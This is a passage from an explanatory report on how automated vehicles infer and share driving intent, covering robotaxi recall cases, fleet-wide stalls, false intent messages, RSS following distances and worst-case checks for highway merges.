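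The standoff in Austin showed that automated cars already meet each other on the road. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* covers an earlier case in which three driverless Waymo cars blocked a street in December 2025 after two of them seemed to touch. The share of automated vehicles will keep changing, but *DRIFT* (2026) notes that studies of mixed traffic typically treat it as fixed instead of modelling how behaviour shifts as it grows. People may also change how they drive, and *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites field experiments on how human drivers follow an automated vehicle.

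### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

Niklasson's system, which builds on work by Lefèvre and others, uses each driver's speed and position to estimate what the driver intends, and separately estimates what the priority rules require. It defines risk as the probability that the two differ. If a car on the highway should give way but its speed shows that it won't, the system raises its risk estimate before it has predicted any collision.

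Another approach is to reduce confidence in a forecast as soon as the observed motion departs from it. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) gives a simulated example in which a car approaches an intersection at 21 metres per second while another, at rest in the right-hand lane, begins a U-turn. A learned predictor had forecast that the second car would stay put or creep forward. When the planner lowered its confidence in that forecast as the turn began, it detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped comfortably. Without that adjustment, it detected the danger at 10 metres, but stopping needed 22 metres even under full braking, so the car ended up in the middle of the intersection and hit the other one. This is a single chosen case, but its cause resembles that of the Zoox recall.

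Some predictors fail for longer than one encounter, for example when snow changes how everyone drives. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, warn that such failures are often silent, because the forecasts still look plausible and the reported uncertainty doesn't rise. Their monitor needs only the stream of prediction errors. It compares each block of recent errors with the normal pattern and keeps a running total:

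$$W_k=\max\{0,\;W_{k-1}+D_k-\zeta\}$$

Here *D<sub>k</sub>* measures how far block *k* is from normal, and ζ is an allowance for ordinary noise. The total falls towards zero in normal driving and climbs if the errors stay unusual. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

A single large prediction error means little, because errors normally switch between a low and a high level. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) had already documented this switching. In Guo and Su's data, the chance of a switch at each step was 15% for cars following each other on a highway, 55% at on-ramp merges and 88% at intersections without signals.

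The monitor beat all five alternatives that Guo and Su tried, but when they set it to catch 95% of failures, it also raised false alarms in 24% of normal cases on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% on the most chaotic city streets. That may be accurate enough for a car to respond by leaving larger gaps for a while, but a car that braked hard at every alarm would be a hazard. The monitor also has to wait for errors to appear. It cannot fully score a five-second forecast until five seconds have passed, and by then the ramp car has travelled 125 metres and has probably already merged.

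## How coordination fails when intent is misread

A monitor that tracks prediction errors can react only after a forecast has gone wrong, so some wrong predictions about other vehicles will reach the planner. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its driving software must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports are the clearest public record of what happens when a planner receives a wrong prediction.

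### Wrong inference

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. The Cruise car's software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into its path, so the Cruise car braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The oncoming car instead left the lane, went straight and hit the rear right side of the Cruise car. Shepardson (2022) reported that the crash injured two people.

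The lane suggested a right turn, but the car was going too fast to make one without first braking hard. Taking a curve with a 12-metre radius at 40 mph (18 metres per second) would require a sideways acceleration of about 27 metres per second squared, roughly three times what ordinary tyres can provide. A planner therefore had good reason to allow for the car either turning or not turning.

Cruise stopped its cars from making such turns and shrank the area they served. On 6 July it released new software to all 80 cars, then gradually brought the turns back. Cruise concluded that the new software would have avoided the crash. Police put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, but a rate based on a single event is very uncertain, and the true rate could be five times higher.

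On 8 April 2025, a passenger car in Las Vegas was slowly pulling out of a driveway towards the lane of a Zoox robotaxi. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep moving, so it slowed and steered right, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. The car instead stopped to yield, and the two collided without injuring anyone. According to the recall report on NHTSA's website, Zoox found in simulation within two days that the error appeared only above 40 mph, and it resumed service on slower routes. All 270 vehicles had new software by 17 April.

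Expecting another car to pull out is cautious only if the automated vehicle responds by slowing down. Steering around the other car's expected position relies on the prediction as much as driving into a gap does.

Even braking can injure people when the prediction behind it is wrong. In April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was speeding up, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind (Zoox). Four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes hit another Zoox vehicle from behind in San Francisco. NHTSA links Zoox's vehicles to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. In its recall report, Zoox states that the software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". Many fallbacks consist of braking, so they carry this risk too.

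### A plan that changes after another car has acted on it

Cruise describes the other driver's move as a sudden change of direction, but the driver may have meant to go straight all along and used an empty lane to pass other cars. An outside observer can't tell a changed plan from a misread one. A declared plan would leave a record that distinguishes them, but the danger would remain because a sender can honestly declare a plan and then have a good reason to drop it.

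Suppose the highway car announces that it will move left, and the ramp car aims for the space this will leave. A motorcycle then appears in the left lane, so the highway car stays where it is. The highway car is no worse off. The ramp car is, because the gap behind the highway car has closed in the meantime. It is travelling at 25 metres per second with 80 metres of ramp left, and the braking it needs to stop within a distance *d* is

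$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

If the ramp car learns of the change at once, it can stop by braking at 3.9 metres per second squared, which is firm but manageable. If the radio loses the update and the next one arrives a second later, the car has 55 metres left and must brake at 5.7 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop.

In simulations by Molina-Masegosa's and Fan's groups, changed and late plans mostly delayed vehicles. The simulations covered lane changes and an intersection, so they are weak evidence about ramp merges, where a car cannot just keep its lane.

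ETSI requires every car's planned trajectory to work without help from others. The requirement guards against this failure, provided that the ramp car keeps such a plan until the gap is physically open. An expiry time in each message would also help, because the receiver would know how long the sender expects the plan to hold.

### Different conventions

Drivers leave most of their intentions unstated because they share conventions, such as all moving to the same side when an ambulance comes up behind them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when two cars have learned opposite rules.

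Researchers further trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One learned US rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they move left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples as questions and answers, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In each test, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images described the simulated scene in words, and each car's model replied with an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". A run failed if the cars' moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

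The US and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for two copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but much of it follows from the experiment's design. If each model follows its own rule, one car goes right and the other goes left, so the 31 failures mainly measure how well the models had learned their rules. Pairing two models with the same training would help check whether the training had simply made them worse at driving. Hammond and colleagues describe the experiment as simple and note that it may not reflect real cases with complex sensors and continuous control.

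Manufacturers are more likely to choose different conventions where no law settles the matter than to give cars sold in the United States Indian traffic rules. They might differ on how long a car should wait at a four-way stop before taking another's turn, or on which car should reverse on a narrow street. Each choice could be sensible, and neither manufacturer would notice a problem while testing only its own cars together.

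Hammond and colleagues point out that two cars on the same road have nearly the same interests, since a crash would harm both far more than getting ahead would help either. Neither would gain by lying, so one could announce its move and the other could follow. The researchers expect coordination problems to persist where decisions take a split second or communication takes too many resources. Cars from different companies would also need a rule for which of them announces first.

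### Plans that are each reasonable but jointly impossible

If four cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment and each waits for the car on its right, none can go, even though all of them are obeying the rule. Computer scientists call this circular waiting. It also happens when two cars meet on a narrow street and physically block each other, because each occupies the stretch of road the other needs. One of them then has to reverse, which may be impossible if a third car has pulled up behind it.

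The best-known standoff between robotaxis of different companies happened in Austin in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's description of a video, a Waymo and a Zoox came face to face on a street with parked cars on both sides, a Tesla Cybercab became involved, and none could get through. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room and went back and forth several times without ending the standoff.

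The explanations for the standoff come from commentators. The 凤凰网 article, uploaded by a user of the site, attributes it to the three companies' separate algorithms, which cannot negotiate through eye contact and gestures as human drivers do. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a post on a blog about driverless cars, suggests that the companies trained their cars for erratic human behaviour and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. Neither account quotes an operator or reports how long the standoff lasted.

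Separate algorithms cannot fully explain the problem, because cars from one company also get stuck. InsideEVs' *‘Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!’* reports that when three Waymos blocked a San Francisco street in December 2025, none of them sounded a horn or backed up. But two of the cars had touched, and software may keep a car in place after contact, so the comparison is imperfect.

A later standoff in Austin had a simpler cause. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports photos by Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. According to Dowling, one Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and ended up facing the Cybercab, while another came up behind. The wrong turn created the conflict, and the second Waymo blocked the way out. Better negotiation between the two brands' cars might have got the rear Waymo to back up,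 but it would not have corrected the turn.

When a conflict persists, ETSI's fallback is for both cars to slow down regardless of priority. This prevents a crash but cannot break a deadlock, so the cars also need a tie-breaker. Each car could choose at random between going and waiting, and try again if both make the same choice. Two cars would have a 50% chance of resolving the deadlock in each round, and about a 3% chance of still being stuck after five rounds. This works only if a car that starts to go can stop again safely, which is realistic at walking pace. Runtime monitors such as CoSafe are designed to detect deadlocks while the vehicles drive, and fleet operators can send instructions from a control room.

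### An error that passes from car to car

In traffic, a wrong forecast can affect vehicles that never came near its cause. Suppose a car brakes at 2 metres per second squared for an obstacle that isn't there, and each car behind it reacts a little late, so it brakes 20% harder than the one in front. The fifth car behind then brakes at about 5 metres per second squared. Shared intent should help, because every follower can receive the first car's plan directly instead of waiting for the car in front of it to brake.

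But shared intent also lets forecasts feed on one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the left lane is blocked ahead. The first car's sensors return a reading that is three times as likely if the lane is blocked, which raises the chance to 25%. The car announces that it will keep right. A second car has seen nothing itself, but it announces the same plan because of that message. A third car receives both announcements and counts each as separate evidence:

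$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3\times 3=\frac{1}{1}$$

The third car now estimates a 50% chance that the lane is blocked. A fourth car that makes the same mistake with three announcements would estimate 75%, although the only evidence is still one sensor reading. The cars could avoid this if each message distinguished what the sender had observed from what it had heard from other cars.

The evidence for this kind of failure is thin. Hammond and colleagues argue in general terms that errors acceptable in one system can compound across a network. In their experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each after every rewrite. Its accuracy gradually declined. A warning that cars relay in sentences might degrade in the same way, though a car can check the road ahead with its own sensors.

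In driving simulations, Molina-Masegosa's group saw braking spread from distant cars to cars near a lane change. IntNet's collision rate rises with more cars, but this could happen without any spreading.

### One fault in many cars

Cars with identical software can all make the same mistake. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes an example from Phoenix on 11 December 2023, when a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo came up from behind, mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January.

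If each human driver had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting that pickup, the chance of two collisions in a row would be one in a million. When two cars run identical software, the second collision is likely once the first has happened. Likewise, if two coordinating cars use the same predictor and both predict that a third car will yield, their agreement adds almost no evidence that it will.

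A fleet can also stall because every car depends on the same people. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), cellular networks. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request human confirmation before crossing. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the answers came late.

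A small overload is enough to cause long waits. Suppose 50 staff can answer 100 requests a minute in total, two each, and the fleet sends 120. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to answer. Cars that stop while they wait can also block others, which may then need help themselves. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent.

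Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also promised an update that would let them cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but a car that asks less often relies more on its own judgement of who will go next. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

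Similar scenes followed in 2026:

- In May, several Waymos drove into the same flooded stretch of road in Austin and stopped there, as Hoodline's *Robotaxis Stall in Austin Floodwaters as Cops, Feds and Lawmakers Pile On* (2026) recounts.
- Over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.
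- In November, 23 Waymos queued behind one van in San Francisco. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, suggests that the van had parked in their lane and that a double solid line kept them from passing it.

These stalls suggest how a prediction error could affect cars across a whole fleet, though none clearly resulted from a misread intention. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the fleet covers 15 US cities. Uniform software also lets one repair reach every car within days or weeks.

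### False messages

The failures described so far are honest mistakes, but a sender can also lie. Someone might broadcast a fake "I will brake" to clear a lane, or a manufacturer might exaggerate how urgently its cars need to go first. Abuse is also possible without hacking. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026) describes a prank that sent 50 cars to one street through ordinary ride orders.

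The standard defences stop some false messages and miss others:

| False message | Main defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges a message | A digital signature that only approved devices can produce | Lies from an approved device |
| Someone records a real message and sends it again | A signed time and position | A copy sent almost immediately, close by |
| An approved sender misstates where it is | Comparison with the receiver's own sensors | Claims about vehicles the receiver cannot detect |
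| One sender pretends to be many | Limits on how many identities a device can use at once | Several stolen devices working together |
| An approved sender misstates its plan | Comparison with how it then moves | Anything it has not yet had time to contradict |

False plans are the hardest false messages to detect because a receiver can check a claimed position against its radar at once, but can't check a claimed plan until the sender acts. A car that falsely broadcasts that it will yield in three seconds behaves exactly like one that will yield for most of that time. Authorities can later revoke its right to send messages, which deters repeat offenders but comes too late to protect the first victim.

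Changing a vehicle's radio identity to protect privacy makes it harder to track the vehicle's broken promises, because other vehicles cannot link the new identity to the old one. The authority that issues the identities can record which ones belong to the same vehicle and disclose this only in cases of abuse.

The strictest remedy is to let messages make a car more cautious but never less so. The ramp car would then slow down if the highway car signaled that it would speed up, but it would not move into a gap because the highway car promised to yield. False promises could no longer cause a crash directly. False warnings could still delay traffic, and if cars braked hard for them, they could cause the same kind of rear-end collisions as Zoox's mistaken predictions. A car should therefore slow gently for an unconfirmed warning unless its own sensors detect a danger.

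This rule also gives up much of the benefit of sharing intent, because the ramp car gains most when a promise lets it merge ahead. ETSI's rule is a compromise: a car can use a promise to choose which manoeuvre to prepare, but must confirm the gap with its own sensors before it moves. A false promise can therefore waste the car's time but can't send it into a gap that doesn't exist.

### How strong the evidence is for each failure

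Ranked by the strength of the evidence, the failures come out in this order:

| Failure | Where it has appeared | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | On roads, in operators' recall reports | Crashes, some with injuries |
| One fault in many cars | On roads, in a recall report and Waymo's account of the power cut | Two minor collisions, blocked streets |
| Jointly impossible plans | On roads, in photos and videos, and in simulation | Blocked streets |
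| Changed or stale plans | In simulation, with the Cruise crash as a possible road case | Failed lane changes |
| Different conventions | In one small simulated experiment | A blocked ambulance in simulation |
| Errors that spread | Mostly argued, with some spreading of braking in simulation | Failed lane changes |
| False intent messages | Argued only | None established |

The ranking partly reflects which systems companies have deployed. Robotaxis constantly infer intent, so wrong inferences have had many chances to cause a crash, but hardly any cars yet act on another car's declared plan. The low rank of false messages is therefore poor evidence that they pose little risk.

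## Checking a manoeuvre against everything the other vehicle could do

The Cruise and Zoox crashes happened after a planner relied on one prediction of what another vehicle would do. A planner can avoid this by checking its manoeuvre against every motion the other vehicle could make. It assumes limits on that vehicle, such as a top speed and maximum acceleration and braking. From these it computes the vehicle's reachable set, all the positions the vehicle could occupy at a given time. It carries out the manoeuvre only if its own car stays clear of that set throughout.

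On a single lane, the reachable set is a stretch of road. For example, a car travelling at 25 metres per second can brake at 4 metres per second squared, or accelerate at 2 up to a top speed of 30 metres per second. After two seconds it will be between 42 and 54 metres further on, and after four seconds between 68 and 114 metres. The set grows quickly, so a check that looks far ahead leaves little room to drive. On real roads the car can also move sideways, and planners usually compute the set with a simplified model that can do everything a real car can and slightly more. Errors from the simplification then make the set too large, which is safer than making it too small.

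Conformal prediction gives regions that contain the other vehicle's actual movement in a chosen share of cases, whereas this check covers every movement within the assumed limits. The check can fail if the other vehicle exceeds those limits.

### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, applied this idea to ordinary traffic in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts into mathematical form five common-sense rules, such as not hitting someone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and treating right of way as something others give. It needs no messages or forecast of anyone's plan.

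The best-known part is the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\,\rho+\tfrac12\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only gently. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time ρ of half a second, acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared, braking by the rear car of at least 4 and braking by the front car of at most 8.

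| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v<sub>r</sub>* ρ | How far the rear car travels at its current speed before it responds | 12.5 m |
| ½ *a*<sub>max,accel</sub> ρ² | The extra distance if it speeds up during that time | 0.25 m |
| (*v<sub>r</sub>* + ρ *a*<sub>max,accel</sub>)² / 2*a*<sub>min,brake</sub> | How far it then needs to stop, braking gently | 84.5 m |
| *v<sub>f</sub>*² / 2*a*<sub>max,brake</sub> | How far the front car travels while it brakes hard (subtracted) | 39.1 m |
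| *d*<sub>min</sub> | The gap needed | 58 m |

A short proof shows that this distance is enough. The rear car brakes less sharply than the front car, so once their speeds are equal the gap only shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps both above zero. Whenever the gap falls below *d*<sub>min</sub>, the rear car must make a "proper response", which means starting to brake within ρ, at *a*<sub>min,brake</sub> or harder, and continuing until the gap is safe again. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap and ends in a safe gap or a standstill, so by induction the rear car never hits the front one.

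When two cars drive towards each other, both have to brake, and the safe distance is the sum of the distances they need to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the model for both directions, assuming that a car comes to a full stop before it changes direction.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that the rules of RSS are more a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than a way of driving. The resulting theorem is meant to ensure only that the car does not cause a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It cannot rule out every crash, because a car boxed in on all sides on a motorway can do nothing to stop a neighbour from steering into it.

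The theorem also fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the example needs a gap of 66 metres, and a rear car that kept exactly 58 metres and behaved as badly as the formula allows would hit it. Assuming unlimited braking would remove this risk, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as already stopped, and the gap would grow to 97 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators set these limits, since they define what a driver may assume about others.

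### Testing whether the ramp car can go first

A following distance covers cars that are already in the same lane. For a merge, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering*, use a method they call conflict analysis. It sorts every situation into three kinds:

- **No conflict:** the ramp car can go first whatever the highway car does.
- **Uncertain:** the outcome depends on what the highway car does.
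- **Conflict:** the ramp car cannot go first whatever the highway car does.

The ramp car should go first only in a situation of the no-conflict kind, and the test for this compares two times:

$$T_{\text{exit}}<T_{\text{arrive}}$$

*T*<sub>exit</sub> is the time the ramp car needs to get its rear bumper out of the conflict zone. For an automated car, Wang and colleagues compute it with the strongest acceleration the car is prepared to use, because the software can reliably carry that out. For a human driver, they use the slowest merge the driver might make. *T*<sub>arrive</sub> is the soonest the highway car could reach the zone. If the highway car has declared bounds on its speed and acceleration, the calculation uses the upper bounds while the message is valid and the car's physical limits after that.

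A lost or expired message therefore makes the test more cautious, because the ramp car uses the same assumptions it would have used without a declaration.

Wang's thesis adds a test for merging behind and works out how early the first status message has to arrive. The hardest case is a ramp car at rest at the edge of the conflict zone. Using the thesis's figures, the ramp car needs about 3.5 seconds to accelerate through the zone, and a highway car at 35 metres per second covers 124 metres in that time. If the first message arrives while the highway car is at least that far away, the ramp car can always merge safely, either ahead or behind, whatever the highway car does next.

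### The merge, worked through

Suppose both cars drive at 25 metres per second, with a top speed of 30 and acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared. The highway car is 80 metres from the conflict zone and the ramp car is 60 metres from it. The zone is 20 metres long and the ramp car is 5 metres long, so the ramp car must travel 85 metres to clear the zone. At full acceleration it reaches top speed after 2.5 seconds and 68.75 metres, then covers the rest at 30 metres per second, so *T*<sub>exit</sub> is 3.04 seconds.

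| What the ramp car knows or assumes | Earliest arrival of the highway car | Latest arrival | Provably safe to go first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status only (it may brake at up to 4 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2) | 2.88 s | Never | No |
| It declares that it will brake at 1 to 2 m/s² | 3.44 s | 3.77 s | Yes |
| It declares only that it will not accelerate | 3.20 s | Never | Yes |

If the ramp car has only status data, it must allow for the highway car accelerating and reaching the zone 0.17 seconds before the ramp car has left it. The highway car could also brake at 4 metres per second squared and stop after 78 metres, just short of the zone. Going first might well work, but the ramp car cannot prove that it would be safe.

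With the declared braking taken into account, the merge passes both tests. When the ramp car leaves the zone, the highway car is still almost 9 metres short of it, so the two are about 29 metres apart. The highway car has slowed to 22 metres per second by then, and the RSS formula, with the limits used above, requires a gap of 21 metres.

The last row of the table shows that the ramp car needs less than the highway car offered. The test uses only the upper bound on the highway car's acceleration, so a promise not to speed up is enough. That promise is also much easier to keep than a promise to brake at 1 to 2 metres per second squared, because the highway car can still brake hard if a child runs into the road. A ramp car that wants to merge behind instead needs the highway car to promise not to slow down too much, and emergency braking would break that promise.

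### When the highway car accelerates after all

If the highway car declares that it will brake but instead accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches the zone after 2.88 seconds, while the ramp car is still inside. The two cars would not collide at that instant, because the ramp car's rear bumper is 15 metres ahead. But both are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the RSS formula requires a gap of 79 metres at that speed. If the ramp car then had to brake, the highway car would probably hit it.

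The ramp car can't simply change its mind either. Stopping short of the zone from 60 metres would take

$$\frac{25^2}{2\times 60}\approx 5.2\ \text{m/s}^2$$

at the very start, which is already close to an emergency stop. After one second of accelerating towards the gap, the ramp car is 34 metres from the zone at 27 metres per second and would need 10.7 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. To keep an ordinary stop at 3 metres per second squared in reserve, it would have to make the final decision about 104 metres before the zone.

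The highway car has to keep its promise for only the first 0.65 seconds. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared for that long, it can then accelerate fully and still arrive too late to meet the ramp car in the zone. The ramp car can still stop short if it starts braking at 8 metres per second squared within the same 0.65 seconds. With these numbers the two periods happen to match, so a ramp car that detected a broken promise instantly could always avoid a collision. A real car takes time to detect one. If it takes 0.3 seconds and the highway car breaks its promise between 0.35 and 0.65 seconds, the ramp car can neither stop short nor clear the zone first.

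The guarantee that the ramp car can safely go first therefore holds only if the highway car keeps within its declared bounds. Safety still depends on an assumption about the highway car, but checking against the worst case reduces that assumption from a whole forecast to one upper limit over a fraction of a second.

### Trials on a test track and on highways

*Experimental Validation of Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering*, by Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, reported the first test with real cars, which the 2024 article extended. At the Mcity test track, a human driver waited in a stopped car 30 metres before a 20-metre conflict zone. A second car approached from 150 metres away at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph). It stayed one lane further over, so nobody was in danger, and a conflict meant only that both cars were level with the zone at the same time.

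The approaching car sent its position and speed every 0.1 seconds. Once a second it sent a 51-byte intent message with bounds on its speed and acceleration for the next ten seconds. The researchers had recorded the waiting driver's merges beforehand to learn how slow they could be. A computer in the waiting car beeped as soon as *T*<sub>exit</sub> for the slowest merge reached or exceeded *T*<sub>arrive</sub>.

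A later warning is better here because the driver can safely go first until it sounds. The table gives the time from the start of each run to the warning. The last two rows come from a simulation of an on-ramp in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that begins at a stop sign. The simulation used speeds recorded from real drivers.

| Approaching car | Status only | With intent |
|---|---|---|
| Test track, cruise control | 2.7 s | 3.4 s |
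| Test track, driver slowing down | 2.8 s | 5.0 s |
| Simulated highway, intent for the next 5 s | 3.1 s | 4.3 s |
| Simulated highway, intent for the next 10 s | 3.1 s | 5.2 s |

Sharing intent helped most when the approaching car was slowing down. With status alone, the computer had to assume that both cars on the track might speed up to 15 metres per second, so it warned at almost the same time for each. Declaring intent changes little for a car on cruise control at 13.4 metres per second, because its speed is already close to the assumed one, but it changes much more for a car that is about to slow down.

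Drivers who started before the warning always merged ahead without a conflict. Those who started shortly after it sometimes did, and those who started much later could only merge behind. In one run the driver started after the beep but accelerated faster than the recorded worst case, and the warning switched off about a second later. In another the warning stayed on and the two cars ended up in the zone together.

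These results are better evidence that the geometry of the test works than that declared intent can be trusted. Wang and colleagues had set the declared bounds by recording the approaching car in the same manoeuvre many times, so the car stayed within them. In the simulation they took the bounds from the car's recorded future, which they acknowledge no real sender could do. Nobody tested what happens when a car leaves its declared bounds.

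Lost radio messages were a smaller problem. On a rural stretch of highway, most intent messages got through at up to 200 metres, and some arrived from as far as 1,000 metres. On an urban highway, where traffic, buildings and overpasses block the signal, reception dropped at shorter distances and more steeply. In the simulation, with ten messages a second, losses hardly affected when the warning came until fewer than one message in five got through. Losses mattered more at lower sending rates, though a longer horizon partly made up for them.

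### Dividing the road between cooperating cars

To stay out of the highway car's way in the merge, the ramp car computes where that car could go. A group of cooperating cars can also compute where each of its members could go and then divide the overlapping areas among them. *Negotiation of drivable areas of cooperative vehicles for conflict resolution* (Manzinger and Althoff, 2017) proposed this for traffic that includes human drivers. *Tactical Decision Making for Cooperative Vehicles Using Reachable Sets* (Manzinger and Althoff, 2018) described a version whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

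Mascetta, Irani Liu and Althoff (2024), in *Rule-Compliant Multi-Agent Driving Corridor Generation using Reachable Sets and Combinatorial Negotiations*, settle the overlaps by auction:

1. Each car computes the positions and speeds it could reach at every tenth of a second, leaving out any that would break a traffic rule or hit a vehicle outside the group.
2. The method divides the road into cells 20 centimetres wide. A cell that only one car can reach goes to that car. Cells that several cars can reach go up for auction in packages.
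3. Each car bids more for a package that gets it further along, lets it drive faster or keeps it close to its route. It also bids more if losing the package would cut off much of the road it could use later, and this has by far the largest weight.
4. A car that is running out of road enters a survival mode, in which only other cars in the same mode can bid against it.
5. Each car plans its own path within the corridor it has won.

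Grouping the cells into fixed packages makes the auction feasible. Allowing any combination of 1,000 cells (a patch of road about 10 by 4 metres) would give up to 2<sup>1000</sup> possibilities, while the auction with fixed packages needs on the order of a million steps.

In one simulated merge, a fast car was closing on a slower one in the same lane while a third car merged. The auction slowed the fast car and sped up the one in front, and both entered the target lane before the third. Mascetta and colleagues also ran a scenario based on real German traffic, with a human-driven car merging. They show a few such examples but no success rates, which is evidence that the method can work but not of how often it does. They also note that the path planning in the last step may find no solution, in which case the car would need a separate fail-safe plan.

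A corridor that ends after a few seconds could leave a car right behind a stopped truck. In *Provably-Safe Cooperative Driving via Invariably Safe Sets*, Irani Liu, Pek and Althoff therefore have the cars negotiate over states from which each can stay safe indefinitely, and use these states as planning targets. The simplest example is keeping a proper following distance.

Vehicles can also negotiate over much shorter periods. In *Distributed Real-Time Vehicle Control for Emergency Vehicle Transit* (2026), vehicles making way for an ambulance tell each other only the next state they want to move to. Vehicles whose chosen states are too close together form a group, and those with lower priority choose again. Each vehicle therefore relies on its neighbours for only one step at a time, which limits the damage from a broken agreement but gives less warning of trouble further ahead.

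All these schemes have the same weakness as the merge. A car has its corridor to itself only if the other cars stay in theirs. Human drivers take no part in the auction, and the automated cars avoid only the places where they predict those drivers will go.

### Whether worst-case checks make cars too timid

The main objection to worst-case checking is that nobody could drive that way. At 25 vehicles per kilometre in a lane, the front bumpers of successive cars are on average 40 metres apart. A car that insisted on the 58 metres calculated above would have to keep dropping back as other drivers filled the gap. Merging with 58 metres clear both in front and behind would be nearly impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this point and warn that a car which changes lane only when nobody else has to adjust would block traffic in most societies.

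They reply by assuming reasonable limits instead of extreme ones. An automated car responds faster than a person and can brake harder. With a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking of at least 7 metres per second squared, the 58 metres shrink to 12. This works well for the gap in front of the car but helps much less with the gap behind, where the following driver may be a slow-reacting human. Passengers must also accept very hard braking in the rare cases when the car needs it.

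The second option is to use the other car's declared intent. In Wang's simulation with recorded traffic, the merge took 7.07 seconds instead of 10.31 when declared intent let the ramp car merge ahead of the other car instead of behind it. As explained above, however, the safety proof then holds only if the other car does what it declared.

A third reply, which Wang calls an opportunistic strategy, gains time without any promise. When going first is uncertain, the ramp car accelerates as if it were going to, but only while it could still brake and merge behind even if the highway car slowed as sharply as its limits allow. It checks this again at each status message. In the simulation, going first became provably safe after 1.4 seconds, and the ramp car finished 29% sooner than one that chose at the start to merge behind. The strategy depends on continued status messages. With none after the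 first, the ramp car did not get to go first and took 16.3 seconds instead of 7.5.

The opportunistic strategy seems the best of the three for a first deployment because a false or broken declaration cannot affect it. A car that uses declared intent can still keep the option of merging behind until its own sensors confirm the gap, as ETSI's rule requires. In the worked merge, the ramp car has almost lost that option at 60 metres, so it would have to start the exchange earlier.

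## Runtime monitors that override unsafe joint plans

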